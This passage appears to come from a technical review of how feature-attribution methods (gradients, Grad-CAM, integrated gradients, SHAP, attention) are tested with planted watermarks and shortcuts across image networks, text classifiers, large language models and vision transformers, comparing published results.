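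The horse and zebra experiment had no balanced condition, so it can't show that signed averages separate an informative watermark from an uninformative one. Recalculating the RIW with signed scores for the cat and dog networks would test this directly, and the same networks could be used to test the plain gradient and Grad-CAM.

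## Whether the results carry over to other images, architectures and text

Yang and Kim concede that a method can do well on their composites and may still give wrong attributions on real photographs. They argue that the composites are still useful because they are an easier test, and a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too.

The argument assumes that almost any method that can pass a hard test would also pass the easy one. If so, failing the easy test is a good reason to reject a method, but passing it is much weaker evidence in the method's favor, because the method could still fail every harder test. The argument also gives no reason to expect two methods that both pass to keep the same ranking elsewhere.

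Even rejecting a method because it fails on the composites is justified only if they are easier than real images in every way that matters, and in some ways they aren't. A pasted dog has a sharper outline than a real one, which makes the test harder for methods that favour edges. A simpler network isn't always easier to explain either. Integrated gradients did worse on Lee and colleagues' small hand-built network than on the trained one.

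For a failure to carry over, it must also come from the method and not from the score. Guided backpropagation has a low model contrast score partly because its maps are sparse, and sparse maps are no reason to expect wrong attributions in other settings.

### Other scores on ordinary photographs

Li and colleagues also compared seven methods on photographs from COCO and PASCAL VOC, using ResNet50 and VGG16 networks. The table gives averages over both collections and both networks. Occlusion covers one square of the image at a time and records how much the class score drops.

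| Method | Insertion | Brightest pixel on the object | Bright area on the object | Correlation between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.434 | 0.750 | 0.217 | −0.239 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.754 | 0.577 | 0.013 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.397 | 0.709 | 0.582 | 0.226 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.384 | 0.551 | 0.470 | 0.990 |
| Occlusion | 0.308 | 0.512 | 0.389 | −0.099 |
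| Integrated gradients | 0.286 | 0.557 | 0.458 | 0.516 |
| Gradient | 0.282 | 0.536 | 0.435 | 0.461 |

The insertion score comes from running the removal test in reverse, restoring pixels to a blurred image. The second score, the pointing game, is the share of images in which the map's brightest pixel lies on the object. The third is the share of the map's bright pixels (those above half the maximum) that lie on the object. The last column compares the maps for the most and least likely classes, and a good method should have a value near or below zero.

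The plain gradient comes last on insertion and second to last in the pointing game, although it had by far the lowest false positive rate on eBAM. The scattered specks in its maps probably explain much of this difference. In insertion, restoring isolated pixels doesn't produce a recognisable piece of an object, and in the pointing game, the brightest speck in a noisy map can be almost anywhere. The false positive rate compares averages over a whole region, so isolated specks affect it less.

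RISE ranks near the top in the pointing game and last on the share of the bright area. Its maps usually peak in the right place but also have diffuse background noise. Both scores are meant to measure how well a map locates the object, so even a small change in definition can move a method from near the top of the ranking to the bottom.

These scores also have weaknesses. Li and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane image where the network's confidence jumps from nearly zero to nearly one when the insertion test restores a few more pixels. They also acknowledge that a method can do badly in the pointing game because the network hasn't learnt to recognise the object.

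The comparison with the false positive results is imperfect because the images and networks differed as well as the score. Calculating insertion scores on eBAM would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scores. Changing only the hyperparameters also changed the rankings, though Li and colleagues give no figures for this.

One negative result does carry over: guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for different classes. Its maps for the most and least likely classes have a correlation of 0.99. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compared maps for the correct class and a random other class, using a different similarity measure and ResNet-50 networks for three datasets, and found an average similarity of 0.98 for guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld showed that the method does respond to a network's weights, but someone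 who wants to know why a network chose one class over another has good reason to reject it.

### Articles in beer reviews

In text, a tester can plant a clue by changing a single word, which avoids the cut edges and missing scenery of edited images. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so that only the articles predicted the label.

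They trained a network that reads each review in both directions and combines its internal states at each word, using attention weights that sum to one. People often treat these weights as a measure of each word's importance. The network was more than 97 per cent accurate, so it must have used the articles. But the articles received only 8.6 per cent of the attention, close to their 7.9 per cent share of the words. Over 11 training runs, they received 10.3 per cent on average.

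In a harder version, only the articles in the first half of each review predicted the label. Those in the second half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. One network put almost all its attention on the first-half articles. Over 11 runs, however, these articles received an average of 15.9 per cent of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. A tester who had trained only that one network would have concluded that attention works very well. The same could happen with BAM, which has only one pair of object and scene models.

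The attention weights may be low because the network's state at each word also contains information about the surrounding words, so the network can get information about a "the" from its state at the next word. The weights may therefore correctly describe which states the network combines but mislead a reader about which words it uses.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, in which one part selects some of the words and a second part classifies the review from those words alone. They trained one version with reinforcement learning and another with a continuous approximation to selecting words. When the models selected roughly 7 to 15 per cent of the words, they found the articles almost perfectly. The exception was the continuous version, which at the lowest selection rate mostly selected the first few words of each review.

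When only half of the articles mattered, both versions still selected almost only articles, but they sometimes included irrelevant ones and missed relevant ones, especially the version trained with reinforcement learning. The design guarantees that unselected words can't affect the classifier directly, but the classifier may ignore some selected words, so rationales can also contain false positives.

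### Planted shortcuts in text classifiers

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) is a better test of the argument from easy to hard because its planted shortcuts vary in difficulty. The researchers inserted invented words into movie reviews and Wikipedia comments. In the easiest case, a single invented word determines the label. In the second, that word counts only if another invented word is also present. In the third, the label depends on the order of two invented words.

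They trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, and BERT, a transformer. On test texts whose labels depended only on the shortcut, every network trained with the shortcut was at least 99.7 per cent accurate. Networks trained on the original texts were 50 per cent accurate, so the rest of the text did not help them predict these labels.

The table gives the results for long movie reviews. Precision is the share of the shortcut's words that appear among a method's top-ranked words, counting the top one for the single-word shortcut and the top two for the others.

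| Network and method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LSTM** | | | |
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| **BERT** | | | |
| Gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
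| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The argument holds up well when the architecture and dataset stay the same. In the paper's main results, no method with a precision below 0.7 on the single word scored above 0.60 on either of the harder shortcuts. But methods that scored above 0.9 on the single word scored from 0.35 to 1.00 on the harder ones.

The argument fails when the architecture changes. On the LSTM, the gradient usually identifies only one word of the ordered pair. A tester who rejected it for that reason would have rejected the best method for BERT. Gradient times input shows the opposite pattern and does better on the LSTM.

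Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which ResNet50 also has. This may be true for text, but in the image results the plain gradient had a much higher model contrast ratio on VGG16, which has no residual connections, than on ResNet50.

The results also depend on details that papers often leave out. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for one word is also a list, which the tester must reduce to a single score. On BERT, using the gradient's length as the score gave precisions of 0.87 to 1.00, while using the average of its components, where positive and negative values cancel, gave only 0.34 to 0.46. For integrated gradients, replacing the zero reference with BERT's mask token raised the precision for the single word in long reviews from 0.59 to 0.99.

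The invented words might also stand out for reasons unrelated to the label, as watermarks do in photographs. Bastings and colleagues reduced this risk for the two-word shortcuts, but not for the single-word one, by adding one of the special words to some ordinary texts without changing the labels. They also trained a network without each shortcut, but used it only to check accuracy. Comparing its attributions with those of the shortcut network would be close to a model contrast score for text, although a better control would be a network trained on texts where the same invented words have no link to the label.

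All these results come from a single training run per condition, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The reversal between architectures is less likely to be chance, because it appears in all three datasets. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method on a network trained so that it must rely on a known feature before using the method to explain the real network. This test network should have the same architecture as the real one, because the results depend so much on architecture.

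### Large language models

A prompt for a large language model often contains worked examples, and a user may want to know which of them determined the answer. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) built prompts in which one example shows which rule applies. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling their number, but turning "vvv" into "vvvvv" shows that the rule is to add two.

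They tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024, and fine-tuned each one on each task so that it could use the decisive example. They then counted how often an attribution method ranked this example first or in the top two. Each prompt had ten examples, so guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time on the first measure and 20 per cent on the second.

Hiding one example at a time generally worked best. Ye and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the task cannot be solved without the decisive example. Among the other methods, gradient size often did better than integrated gradients and attention weights. No method was reliable across tasks and models, and some often failed even when the model only had to look up a value stated in the prompt.

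Gradient-based methods generally did worse on larger models, while asking the model itself which example was most informative worked better on them. If these trends continue, results from small models may overstate how well gradients explain large ones. But the six models come from three families, so differences other than size may also contribute to the trends.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied SHAP to 32,768 features inside GPT-2 Small, a much smaller language model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's activations into more interpretable parts. The researchers compared pairs of sentences that differed only in a known change of sentiment. SHAP identified the effects of inserted sentiment with an AUROC of 0.792, but its AUROC for deleted sentiment was 0.520,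 hardly better than guessing. Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness with missing watermarks.

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes a test that resembles BAM's comparisons between inputs. The test inserts irrelevant features into prompts for coding tasks and checks whether a version of SHAP gives them low attribution. Some of the insertions are random noise and others look like normal parts of a prompt. The test is fair only if the model ignores the insertions. A sentence irrelevant to the task can still change the code a model writes, and a high attribution may then be correct.

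Generated text raises a further problem because the model produces one word at a time, and each word depends on the earlier ones. Suppose a trigger in the prompt determines the first word of the answer, and that word determines the rest. An attribution for the fifth word may give most of the credit to the first four and little to the trigger, even though the whole answer depends on the trigger. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns against treating credit for generated words as an answer to a question about the prompt. A planted-trigger test therefore has to specify which output is being explained and which inputs can receive credit.

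### Vision transformers and newer methods

Yang and Kim calculated their three scores only on ResNet50. Li and colleagues added VGG16 for the model contrast score and the input dependence rate, but did not calculate the input independence rate. Schrouff and colleagues' contrast for concepts also covers EfficientNet-B3. These are all convolutional networks, and none of the transformer or language model studies described here reports any of the three scores.

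The definitions allow such a test on a vision transformer. The first two scores would require training new classifiers on the existing composites, but the third would not. For now, the evidence on vision transformers comes from other tests.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* trained four networks, including the vision transformer Swin-Tiny, to recognise shapes on cluttered backgrounds. All four were about 99 per cent accurate. The study used the known positions of the shapes mainly to find out which evaluation scores to trust, by comparing each score with the similarity between a method's map and the true shape.

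Average Drop, a widely used score, agreed least with the true shapes. It measures how much the network's confidence drops when the input is only the highlighted parts of the image. A useless map that gives almost every pixel a value of 0.5 scored about as well as real attribution methods. The score that agreed best, ARCC, combines a removal test with measures of how compact and stable a map is. LayerCAM and Score-CAM are relatives of Grad-CAM, applied here to an early layer. Here are some of ARCC's averages for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, where higher is better.

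| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

DeepLIFT is the best of ten standard methods on VGG11 and the worst on Swin-Tiny. The standard errors are only about 0.01, so the choice of photographs can't explain the reversal. The difference between convolutional networks and transformers can't fully explain it either, because DeepLIFT also does badly on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. However, nobody knows the correct attribution maps for these photographs, and the score, which works well on simple shapes, may work less well on them.

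In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. Grad-CAM usually ranked second of five methods on the convolutional networks, while its adaptation for transformers ranked last of five on both transformers. However, the adaptation was compared with a different set of methods, most of which had been designed for transformers.

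The ranking of methods also depended on the question being asked. On ResNet-50 with COCO photographs, integrated gradients did better than SHAP on an ordinary deletion test, but SHAP did better on all four of Elisha and colleagues' new scores, which cover questions such as why an image shows a sports car and not a convertible. They adapted some methods for these questions, so the scores were not the only thing that changed. The new scores also rely on blacking out pixels, so they have the usual faults of removal tests.

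Some newer versions of integrated gradients use image generators. These versions replace the black reference with noise that a generator matches to the image, and the straight line with a curved path through generated images. To test whether these changes help, Kavak and Wachinger undid them one at a time. They used three datasets and two models, a ResNet-50 and a transformer called PVT-v2-B2, and made 48 statistical comparisons for each change and generator.

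Straightening the path improved the result in 33 comparisons and worsened it in 3 when the generator was a diffusion model. With a second generator, it improved the result in 10 and worsened it in 13. Giving each image the noise reference of another image helped more often than it hurt with both generators. A single random noise reference, with no generator, usually did as well or better. Any advantage over ordinary integrated gradients therefore seems to come mostly from replacing the black reference.

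Averaging over 16 random noise references ranked first on seven of nine scores. But this study didn't plant a feature with known importance, and its removal tests may favour this method. The tests replace pixels with the dataset's average colour, which is probably much closer to the medium grey that the noise references average out to than to black. The method and the tests therefore measure importance from similar starting points. Applying the method to networks that must rely on a planted feature would show whether it still does better when the test doesn't favour it.
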